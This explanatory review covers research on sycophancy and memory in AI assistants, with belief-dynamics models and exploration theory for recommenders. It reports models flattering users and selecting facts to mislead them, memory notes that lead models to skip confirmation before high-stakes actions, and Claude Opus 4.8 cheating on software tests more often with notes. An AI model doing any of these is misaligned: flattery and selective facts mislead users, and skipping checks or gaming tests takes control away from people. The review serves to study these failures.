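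On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and were tightly clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The instructions made agreement likely by describing the authority as having expertise, assigning the simulated people a level of trust in it, and forbidding them to call the issue complex. No outside evidence arrived during the 200 rounds. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can occur in verbal exchanges as well as in numerical models, but it provides little evidence of how strong the loop is among real people. It also cannot show that the group converged on a falsehood, because the topics have no agreed answer.

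Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts typically were. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

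They tested two predictions. The first was that diversity would fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4. Among those using GPT-3.5-turbo, the main measure of diversity rose, but of all six measures, three rose and three fell. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall among heavy ones. Some of the rise may be due to selection, since people who find a chatbot repetitive tend to stop using it, leaving those who keep finding new things to ask.

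The second prediction was that the trend would bend downwards whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, it did so at all three replacements for which there was data. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for the user and many other factors, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

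These results are weak evidence for the loop even across a whole population. The drops may occur because a new version is better at some tasks and attracts more of them, and Qiu and colleagues write that they are not certain of the cause. The results have even less bearing on Ana's assistant, because the suspected loop involves retraining on many people's data, whereas a loop between Ana and her assistant would mainly involve notes about her. A narrower set of concepts in someone's messages also doesn't show that any of their beliefs are false.

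In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) study something closer to the loop between one user and one assistant. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, mostly from a support group for those who feel that chatbots have harmed them. They used a language model to mark each message that endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each such message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user than when it assumed that the chatbot only echoed the user.

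A user's delusional message initially affected the chatbot about four and a half times as strongly as a chatbot's delusional message affected the user. But the user's influence faded faster, and after about two more turns the chatbot's was stronger. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

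None of the belief models above includes that last pathway. It could matter more for an assistant with memory, since a note saved in March can affect an answer in October. But the 19 people are an extreme group, and human raters would not have flagged about a third of the user messages that the language model flagged. The order of messages also can't establish what caused what, because a worsening illness could drive both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

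### A perfect reasoner and a flattering assistant

In a model by Chandra and co-authors from February 2026, the user trusts the assistant completely and reasons perfectly from what it tells her. The trade publication PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes it in detail. The question has two possible answers, one of them true. Suppose Ana wants to know whether the company that has offered her a job is in financial trouble, and suppose that it is. She starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

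1. Ana states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the company is sound, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to trouble, and would have a 40% chance if the company were sound.
3. It reports one fact to her, truthfully or not.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the assistant picked the fact at random and reported it honestly.

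The sycophancy rate π is the probability that the assistant panders in step 3. When it panders, it reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it accurately.

Chandra and co-authors ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. They counted how often the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which they took as the level at which someone might act on it. Each report multiplies or divides Ana's odds that the company is sound by 1.5, so it takes twelve more reassuring reports than worrying ones to make her 99% sure that it is.

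With an impartial assistant (π = 0), Ana seldom becomes certain of the wrong answer. An unlucky run of facts can cause it, but on these settings the risk is below 0.8%. At π = 1 the risk reaches one half, because no information from the world reaches Ana. She is as likely to become certain of one answer as of the other, and the opinions she voices early on largely decide which. PPC Land reports that the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline at every positive value of π, including 0.1. Another simulated assistant made things up just as often but without regard to Ana's opinion. It also caused false certainty, but significantly less often, so the pandering does harm beyond that of the false statements.

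One remedy is to require the assistant to report only true facts but let it choose which. This lowered the rate of false certainty substantially, but the rate was still significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1, because the assistant can mislead Ana by leaving facts out. In the simulation it had only two facts to choose from, so when she said that the company was sound, it found a reassuring one 64% of the time. With ten facts it would find one more than 99% of the time, so the rule against lying would hardly restrict it, and an assistant that can search the web has thousands of facts to choose from.

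The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and co-authors modelled a user who knows how a pandering assistant chooses its answers but has to estimate how often it panders (π). Her risk was far lower, with the highest rates near 1% instead of 50%. It remained significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then fell from about 0.6 upwards, because constant flattery is easy to detect. She then rightly stops listening, but she also learns nothing, so her belief stays near 50%. Combining the two remedies still left a risk above the baseline when π was 0.2 or more. An assistant that selected true facts misled this suspicious user more than one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

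The warning works so well here partly because the simulated user is an ideal statistician. PPC Land mentions a real user, Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show more generally why the user makes no progress. In their model she picks a hypothesis *h*\* in proportion to how probable she finds it, given her initial evidence *d*₀. The assistant then invents an example *d*₁ that would be typical if *h*\* were true. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have received, her belief in any hypothesis *h* afterwards is

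$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

which is exactly what it was before. A thousand users would be no closer to the truth on average, but each one who kept hearing examples tailored to her first guess would grow more certain of it. She needs no bias of her own for this to happen, only the mistaken assumption that the examples come from the world.

### Impartial answers as an exploration floor

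In Chandra and co-authors' model, 1 − π is the share of answers the assistant chooses regardless of the user's view. A rule that guaranteed a minimum for this share would be a kind of exploration floor. The argument below is an inference from their model, not something they found or proposed.

A floor lowers the risk without removing it, since even an assistant that is impartial 90% of the time causes more false certainty than one that is always impartial. The figures below are rough estimates, based on the model's settings, of how much a floor of a given size would help. They assume the worst case, in which every answer outside the floor panders to Ana and may be invented. They give the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer, however long the conversation lasts, so they are somewhat higher than they would be for 100 rounds.

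| Share of impartial answers | Chance of false certainty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 100% | 0.8% |

A floor of 5% has almost no effect here, though it was enough to stop a greedy assistant from getting stuck on the wrong briefing style. When the assistant was learning Ana's tastes, a rare trial of the other style gave it information that nothing later cancelled. Here, impartial answers have to change Ana's mind, and pandering answers undo their effect. Once she is sure that the company is sound, each pandering answer moves her one step further from the truth, while an impartial one moves her back by only a fifth of a step on average, because 40% of the facts are misleading. She drifts back towards the truth only if more than five answers in six are impartial. If the assistant must stick to true facts and has two to choose from,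 the share of impartial answers needed falls to about 58%.

These percentages depend on settings that Chandra and co-authors chose because they seemed plausible, and stronger evidence would lower them. A single audited set of accounts might settle the question for Ana. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, too, weak outside evidence only slightly reduces confidence in a false belief, but strong enough evidence reverses the belief. If that is right, a few impartial answers that provide strong evidence could do more to correct a false belief than many that provide weak evidence.

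A floor also limits only the worst case. An assistant whose ordinary answers are honest has a low π without any floor, so reducing sycophancy directly would achieve the same thing. The impartial answers must concern the question on which Ana may be wrong, since she would learn nothing about the company's debts from articles about glaciers.

Batista and Griffiths provide some experimental support for the value of impartial answers. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, given that 2-4-6 obeyed it. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how sure they were. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another set that obeyed the rule.

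| How the chatbot chose the examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Choosing examples without regard to the guess worked best, apparently even better than choosing examples that contradicted it. If someone guesses "increases by 2", the set 2-8-14 refutes that but not "any increasing numbers", whereas a random set may refute both. Ana's assistant might therefore help her more by reporting a fair sample of what is known about the company than by arguing the opposite of whatever she says.

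The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had no stakes for participants. People who saw random examples were also more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which may have distorted the comparison. The random group saw only impartial examples, so the experiment didn't test the effect of requiring a small minimum share of them.

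Whether Ana can tell which answers are impartial may matter as much. In the model she can't, so she gives flattery and evidence the same weight. If the assistant reliably labelled its impartial answers, she could base her belief on those alone, and her risk of false certainty would stay below 0.8% whatever the size of the floor. A small floor would then only make her wait longer for enough evidence to decide about the job.

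## What has been measured in assistants and in their users

The results of the models of user and assistant depend heavily on how often the assistant panders and how readily the user believes it. Researchers measured pandering by assistants many times in 2026, mostly with simulated users. The evidence about real people comes mainly from experiments that last a single conversation.

### Two weeks of real chats

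Jain and colleagues studied real users instead of the usual simulated ones. They paid 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot, based on GPT 4.1 Mini, for their everyday text questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, giving them a student's full chats, a memory profile extracted from those chats, or no history.

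The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
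| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

The changes are in percentage points, so Gemini cleared the user of all blame roughly 75% of the time with a memory profile, compared with 30% without one.

A profile contains less information than the chats it comes from, yet in three of the five models it did much more harm. Jain and colleagues suspect that the cause was the instruction to personalise that came with the profile. Two other results support this. Adding random conversations about facts and writing tasks, with nothing about the user in them, raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. In the two models where the researchers could check, how well the model had understood the student's personality made no significant difference. So if Ana's assistant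 takes her side against her sister, it may be because something in its input makes it try to please her, not because it knows her well.

The researchers had to build their own profiles, because the makers do not let outside programs use their memory features. They also limited answers to 75 words, which leaves little room for criticism. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time.

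In the politics test, the students read explanations of ten policy topics, which the models wrote with and without access to the students' chats. They rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Access to the chats made no significant difference by itself. But ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model could guess a student's views very accurately than when it could not guess them at all. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%. The researchers did not test memory profiles here, although profiles had raised agreement most in the advice test. They also did not examine whether a closer match changes anyone's views over time.

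### Notes that lose their context

Memory can do harm when the system writes a note, when it retrieves one, or when the model acts on it. Several benchmarks from 2026 let researchers separate these steps, and in their results most of the harm comes from writing notes and acting on them.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used questions with agreed answers from tests of science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user voices a misconception that points to a wrong answer. The tested model then got the question in a new session, along with either the whole conversation or the notes a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history now gave the user's wrong answer.

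On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from a system called Mem0. On the science and medical questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%. Ana's questions about her sister are more like the moral ones.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the content and the wording around it separately. These are the rates of sycophancy on the moral questions:

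| Content | Neutral wording | Presented as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Presenting the same conversation as memory added about 9 points, and replacing it with extracted notes added about 15. The notes were very short and mostly recorded the user's side, and Mem0 averaged only 1.3 of them per conversation. When the assistant had pushed back against the misconception, Mem0's rate was 42.1%, barely lower than the 43.7% after a supportive assistant. With Zep, another memory system, pushback lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%, presumably because its notes preserve some of what the assistant said.

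Suppose Ana says that her sister is jealous, and the assistant suggests that her sister may just be tired. A system like Mem0 may store only Ana's claim. It would probably do better if Ana accepted the suggestion, since Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the correction.

Bensal and colleagues also replaced the notes with short summaries that covered both sides of the conversation. This cut sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly raised accuracy on a separate recall test. Much of the harm therefore comes from how current systems extract notes, and a system can avoid that harm while still remembering the user.

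In that study, the memory systems extracted notes automatically. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let sixteen models decide what to write down, using two popular programs for running personal agents. In one task, the user insists that discarding belongings is never right and that people should catalogue and store everything. In a later chat, the user asks for a beginner's guide to decluttering for clients. The agent can draw only on its own notes, and its guide tells clients to catalogue every item.

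Across 1,600 such tasks, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Some of this gap may arise because a model that readily accepts a claim is also more likely to save it. The gap shrank to 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and to 25.3 points when they compared runs of the same model in the same program.

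Stopping the agent from saving the claim is a better test of cause and effect. The researchers tried this on one model, MiniMax-M3, by giving it a strong instruction before it could write anything. Failures fell from roughly 36% to 30%. The agent saved the claim only about nine percentage points less often, which would account for about three of the roughly six points if each note adds 30 points of risk. The instruction probably also made the model write more careful notes, because fewer of the remaining ones overstated the claim.

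In 38.8% of runs without the instruction, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, as a stable preference, a background fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user. The user's phrasing also mattered. One of the two programs saved 23% of claims that users expressed as opinions, but 74% of the same claims when users presented them as notes they had written themselves.

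### Harmless requests that become rules

An assistant's note can mislead even if everything the user said was reasonable. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed this with six frontier models. In one experiment, a user tells the assistant to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The assistant then writes itself a note such as "do not ask for confirmation". A judge model rated 93% of these notes as broader than the user's instruction.

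The researchers then gave the models high-stakes tasks from everyday life that called for checking with the user first. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always checked. With a note from the coding chore in memory, Sonnet went ahead without checking in 79% of cases and Opus in 58%. Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

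Their experiments on feedback are closer to Ana's situation. Simulated users who had lost a job or a pet asked for kindness, and five Claude models wrote notes about it. In later sessions, the models compared two poems and believed the weaker one was the user's. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem 21% of the time without a note and 55% of the time with one. It also missed 29% of wrong solutions in the user's mathematics with a note, compared with 22% without one.

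Other users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down. The notes from these conversations made the models find faults that weren't there. Opus 4.7 objected to about 1% of sound arguments without such a note and about 60% with one. So if Ana gets tired of flattery and asks once for blunt criticism, her assistant may start criticising sound work too. She would then learn as little from its criticism as she did from its praise, since both would depend more on the note than on her work.

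### Filtering what the assistant retrieves

A developer could leave the notes as they are and retrieve fewer of them. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersistBench* by retrieving only memories whose text was similar enough to the question. As they raised the similarity threshold from 0 to 60%, the rate of sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model selected the memories instead, fewer irrelevant ones got through, but sycophancy barely changed. Memories that lead to sycophancy can be relevant to the question, as a user's belief about her sister is when she asks about her sister.

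*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for selective filters. Removing all memory greatly reduced both sycophancy and accuracy, whereas a selective filter preserved much more of the accuracy and still reduced sycophancy about objective facts.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems. Those based on retrieval rarely supplied the user's interaction preferences when the model needed them. Keeping the preferences in a file helped, but the models then applied them in the wrong contexts.

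A search is even less likely to find a preference that the user never stated. Suppose Ana mentions a promotion but never says that she now wants a two-minute briefing. A search for her news preferences will probably return the old ones. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, in which life events change what simulated users want, replacing the full history with search results lowered every model's accuracy. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right answer 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than random guessing. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history.

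Systems also differ in how often they use outdated preferences. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), GPT-5.5 used an expired preference in 25.7% of cases when it had a textual memory. With retrieval from Mem0, the rate was 51.4%.

### Acting on a memory that should not count

A model may give a memory too much weight even when it has the right information. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the wrong answers of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to their causes. With three of the memory systems, 61–62% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In some questions, solid evidence conflicted with something the user had once said, such as that they liked a laptop with inferior specifications. One system, A-Mem, retrieved both the evidence and the user's remark every time, but Qwen3-8B answered only 26% of these questions correctly. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash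 answered 83% correctly with the same system, so this part of the problem depends heavily on the model.

Xiang and colleagues also tried two simple remedies on DeepSeek. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points on average, depending on the memory system. A reminder to use memory only when appropriate helped in some conflicts with evidence, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions where the model should have used the user's preferences.

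The raw transcripts in the experiments by Liang and colleagues are further evidence about this step, because a transcript records exactly what the user asked for and in what situation, so any overreach must come from how the model acts on it. Transcripts alone led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to skip the necessary check in 10 to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task, and notes usually led them to skip it more often.

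Models also tend to apply a remembered preference where it isn't called for. *PairPref* (2026) tested eight models on pairs of situations with the same remembered preference, where only one situation in each pair called for using it. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* compared what people want with what models do when a user's preference is settled, has become uncertain, or has changed. Annotators read 500 dialogues in five languages and chose the reply they preferred. The researchers then classified replies from eight models by their main strategy.

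| State of the preference | People preferred a reply that acts on the old preference | Models mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 90.4% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% |
| Changed | 6.2% | 52% |

When a preference had become uncertain, people were almost evenly split over whether they preferred replies that asked an open question, checked whether the old preference still held, or offered several options. The first two are ways to explore by asking, and the third comes close. So in these cases people wanted the assistant to explore, but most of the time it didn't.

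The models seemed better at recognizing suitable replies than at writing them. Under uncertainty, they picked a suitable reply from four candidates 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. When the researchers named the right strategy, the models carried it out on 95% of turns. Gemma 2 showed a similar gap in the bandit games, where it reasoned correctly but then chose greedily. However, the annotators were judging other people's conversations, and Ana might find the same questions tiresome if she had to answer them every morning before her briefing.

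### How to read the failure rates

Pulipaka and colleagues report a median sycophancy failure rate of about 97% across 18 models. The lowest rate was 59%, for GPT-5.2. They searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The median therefore shows that such failures are easy to find, but it is weak evidence of how often Ana would meet one.

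Newer models do much better on some of these tests. In the agent tests by Mao and colleagues, the failure rate in one of the two programs fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. Across the newest models from four makers, a saved note still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. Memory may therefore account for a larger share of failures as failures become less common.

The progress is uneven, though. Liang and colleagues also gave models the legitimate task of repairing outdated software tests and had them keep notes on how they did it. On later tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated 74% of the time with its notes and 29% without them. The older Sonnet 4.6 cheated only slightly more with notes, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, hardly changed.

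Most of these tests measure sycophancy or the misuse of a preference, which are different from narrowing. They rarely measure whether the range of an assistant's answers shrinks over months. Nearly all the users are simulated, so the tests cannot measure whether anyone's interests or beliefs narrow.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then studied the effects on real users in preregistered experiments, for which they had fixed the analysis in advance. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

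After the sycophantic conversation, participants were more convinced they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. This is a problem for any assistant that learns from reactions. If Ana's assistant tells her she was right about her sister, she may reward an answer that makes them less likely to reconcile.

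Participants reported their intentions soon after a single conversation, so the experiments cannot show whether some called their sister the next day anyway or whether others became more certain with each further chat.

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects on political opinions. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. The researchers attributed the change in attitudes to the sycophantic chatbot's one-sided selection of facts, and participants' enjoyment to its validation. This result fits the simulations by Chandra and co-authors, in which an assistant misled its user by choosing which true facts to report. It also suggests that a rule against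 flattering language would make the chatbot less pleasant without making it much less persuasive.

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased. If Ana reacts the same way, an assistant that occasionally argues against her may lose her trust just when it gives her something new to consider.

Neither set of experiments used long-term memory. Memory often makes assistants more sycophantic, and sycophantic answers make people more certain, so it is reasonable to expect memory to make people more certain. However, these experiments did not test both steps on the same people.

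### When ratings train the model

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

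OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with a small group of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it based on these results. None of the tests it used to decide on the launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

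The account comes from the company itself, and because several things changed at once, nobody can tell how much the ratings contributed. The ratings were also pooled across users rather than given by one person to one assistant. Still, the episode confirms that users outside the laboratory can seem satisfied while the quality of advice declines. A reward based on Ana's ratings alone could fail in the same way, and there would be no other users to notice the problem for her.

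### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems have a longer record, and in the best-known recent experiments even heavily slanted political recommendations had little effect on participants' attitudes to policy. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and altered YouTube's actual recommendations to make them balanced or politically slanted.

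This is evidence against the idea that a slanted selection quickly changes people's minds. It is weaker evidence about slow change, because the exposure was short. The researchers also acknowledge that academic experiments of a practical size cannot detect very small effects. A shift too small to detect after one session could still matter if it accumulated every morning for a year, although it could equally fade by the next day.

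Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found changes in attitude after brief conversations with chatbots. One explanation is that a chatbot can address a person's own reasons, while a recommender only chooses among videos made for everyone. This is a guess, because the two projects used different topics, measures and comparison groups. If it is right, the YouTube results will underestimate how much an assistant can change attitudes when it gives advice, but may be a better guide to its effect when it prepares a news briefing.

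Researchers at Google have tested exploration on live services with billions of users. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that made a recommender show people more material outside their known interests. The researchers linked serendipity (recommendations that are unexpected and welcome) to a better long-term experience, which they measured by whether casual users became regular ones.

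*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why companies may overlook such benefits. Ordinary trials often find that exploration leaves engagement unchanged or lowers it, because the drawbacks are immediate and the benefits come later. Much of the benefit also reaches people outside the group that explored. The researchers therefore divided both the videos and the users into separate groups, so that each group benefited only from its own exploration. They found that exploration increased the number of videos that reached an audience, and linked this increase to a better experience for users.

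The benefit to other people hardly applies to Ana, whose exploratory briefings can help only her. The 2021 results are more relevant because they concern whether the same person discovers new interests, but the measure of success was increased use of the service. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were also more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so frequent use alone cannot show that exploration has broadened anyone's interests. The four-week study of health messages tested something closer to a personal assistant, but its main measure was how helpful people found each message.

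### A year with memory on or off

No study has followed people's views for a year or more while some used an assistant with memory and others used the same assistant without it. Liang and colleagues call for tests of deployed memory systems with real users and long histories. The parts of such a study already exist in separate projects. Li and colleagues surveyed people's preferences repeatedly over 13 weeks, without giving anyone an assistant. Jain and colleagues gave people an assistant but did not track their views. The WildChat records cover a year of real use but have no comparison group.

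The study would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them. About 600 per group would be enough if people's answers at the start had a correlation of 0.8 with their answers at the end. Researchers would have to recruit more than that, because some people would drop out over a year. They would also have to keep surveying those who gave up the assistant, since the people who stay may be the ones it suits best.

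A third group could use an assistant that has memory and explores at a fixed rate. Comparing this group with the other two would show whether exploration offsets any effect of memory. The surveys would need to cover people's interests and the alternatives they have lost, as well as their opinions. A company such as OpenAI could run this study most easily, because it can already turn memory on or off for each account.

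## What formal exploration guarantees promise

Nobody has run a study like that, so the most definite statements about exploration are still theorems. Each theorem holds for every user who fits its assumptions, but Ana may not fit them. Most of these theorems limit regret as a function of *T*, the number of answers the assistant gives. If regret grows in proportion to *T* (linear regret), Ana loses the same share of good mornings forever. If it grows more slowly, for example in proportion to √*T*, her average loss per morning shrinks towards zero. These growth rates leave out constant factors and often logarithms, so they are a better guide to the long run than to a particular year.

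### A user who never changes

In the earlier briefing example, headlines (style A) please Ana on 60% of mornings and three stories in depth (style B) please her on 80%. A greedy assistant may drop B for good after one bad morning. To avoid this mistake, an assistant has to keep trying whichever style looks worse, and *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) proves how often it must do so.

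They considered rules that do well whatever the approval rates happen to be, meaning that regret always grows more slowly than any power of *T*, even *T* to the power 0.01. Under any such rule, if *N* is the number of mornings on which the assistant uses style A, then for large *T* the expected value of *N* is at least about

$$\frac{\ln T}{D}, \qquad D = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105$$

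*D* measures how much evidence one reaction to style A provides, on average, that A's rate is 60% and not 80%. The assistant needs this evidence because A might be slightly better than B but have had a run of bad luck. To make wrongly rejecting A rare enough, the assistant needs about ln *T* units of evidence, and each try of A supplies 0.105 on average.

Over 1,000 mornings, this means 66 tries of the worse style and about 13 fewer good mornings. Over 3,650 mornings, or ten years, it means 78 tries and about 16 fewer good mornings. Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that needs no more tries than this in the long run, so the guarantee is achievable.

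The formula is accurate only for large *T*. For the first 20 mornings, it would require 29 tries of style A, which is impossible. *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) compares the formula with simulated regret for six options that succeed between 0.5% and 5% of the time. After 2,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 124, but choosing at random would lose only about 53. The figures of 66 and 78 are therefore rough.

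The share of mornings spent on style A falls from 6.6% over the first 1,000 mornings to 2.1% over the ten years. By the end of the tenth year, the assistant tries style A about once a year. This guarantee therefore deals with a stuck picture, as long as the user stays the same. It does not prevent a shrinking offer, because an assistant that succeeds uses style B almost every day.

Suppose that in her eleventh year Ana gets busier, and headlines begin to please her on 90% of mornings. The assistant may not try them again for a year, and when it does, 78 old reactions will outweigh the new one. It would notice sooner if she tired of style B, which it uses nearly every day. But even if B began to please her only 40% of the time, its average over all those years would take almost another ten years to fall from 80% to 60%.

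Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any policy whose regret grows only logarithmically for a user with fixed tastes has this weakness. Its regret can grow at least as fast as *T*/ln *T*, which is nearly linear, for a user whose tastes change abruptly. Such a policy tries the discarded option so rarely that a change can go undetected for a long time.

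### Exploration floors and changing tastes

One remedy is to forget old reactions. Garivier and Moulines analysed two methods: giving older reactions less weight and using only the most recent ones. If each reaction loses 1% of its weight per morning, one from a year ago counts about a fortieth as much as one from today. With the right settings, both methods come close to a regret of order √*T*, which no policy can improve on when tastes may change.

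That result assumes a clear gap between the best option and the others. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, the standard method of using only recent reactions can have regret of order *T*^(2/3) after a single change, however many recent reactions it uses.

Another remedy is an exploration floor, which requires the assistant to always spend a fixed share of mornings on the style that looks worse. Suppose that after three years headlines begin to please Ana on 90% of mornings while style B stays at 80%, and that the assistant needs to try headlines 20 times to detect the change. The table shows what she loses over ten years under such a floor.

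| Share of mornings | Time until it notices | Good mornings lost | Good mornings lost if she never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 256 | 0 |
| 1% | 2,000 mornings | 201 | 7 |
| 5% | 400 mornings | 60 | 37 |
| 20% | 100 mornings | 101 | 146 |

A 5% exploration floor gives Ana 37 fewer good mornings if her preferences never change, but nearly 200 more if they do. With a 20% floor, the assistant detects the change within months, but Ana has fewer good mornings overall because it keeps giving her a style she likes less.

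The best share *s* to spend on exploring depends on how often Ana's tastes change. The loss from exploring is proportional to *sT*, and the loss from noticing changes late is proportional to *M*/*s*, where *M* is the number of stretches in which her tastes stay the same. The total loss is lowest when *s* is proportional to √(*M*/*T*), which makes the total proportional to √(*MT*). To choose the best share, a developer would therefore need to know in advance how often her tastes will change.

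*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) avoids this problem by varying the amount of exploration. After each change it detects, the assistant tries every option again, then waits longer and longer between rounds of trials until it detects another change. Its regret is of order √(*MT*), ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the number of options, even though it doesn't know *M*. In simulations, this generally did better than exploring a constant share of the time. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) extends the method to options that keep changing while nobody is choosing them, as Ana's interest in science might.

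For one person, this can be very slow. With one natural setting of the method, the gap between exploration rounds grows from about 21 mornings after 100 mornings to about 100 mornings after 2,500. If Ana stayed the same for eight years and then changed, the 20 tries needed to notice the change would take another seven years. Exploring on a constant 5% of mornings would still take 400 mornings.

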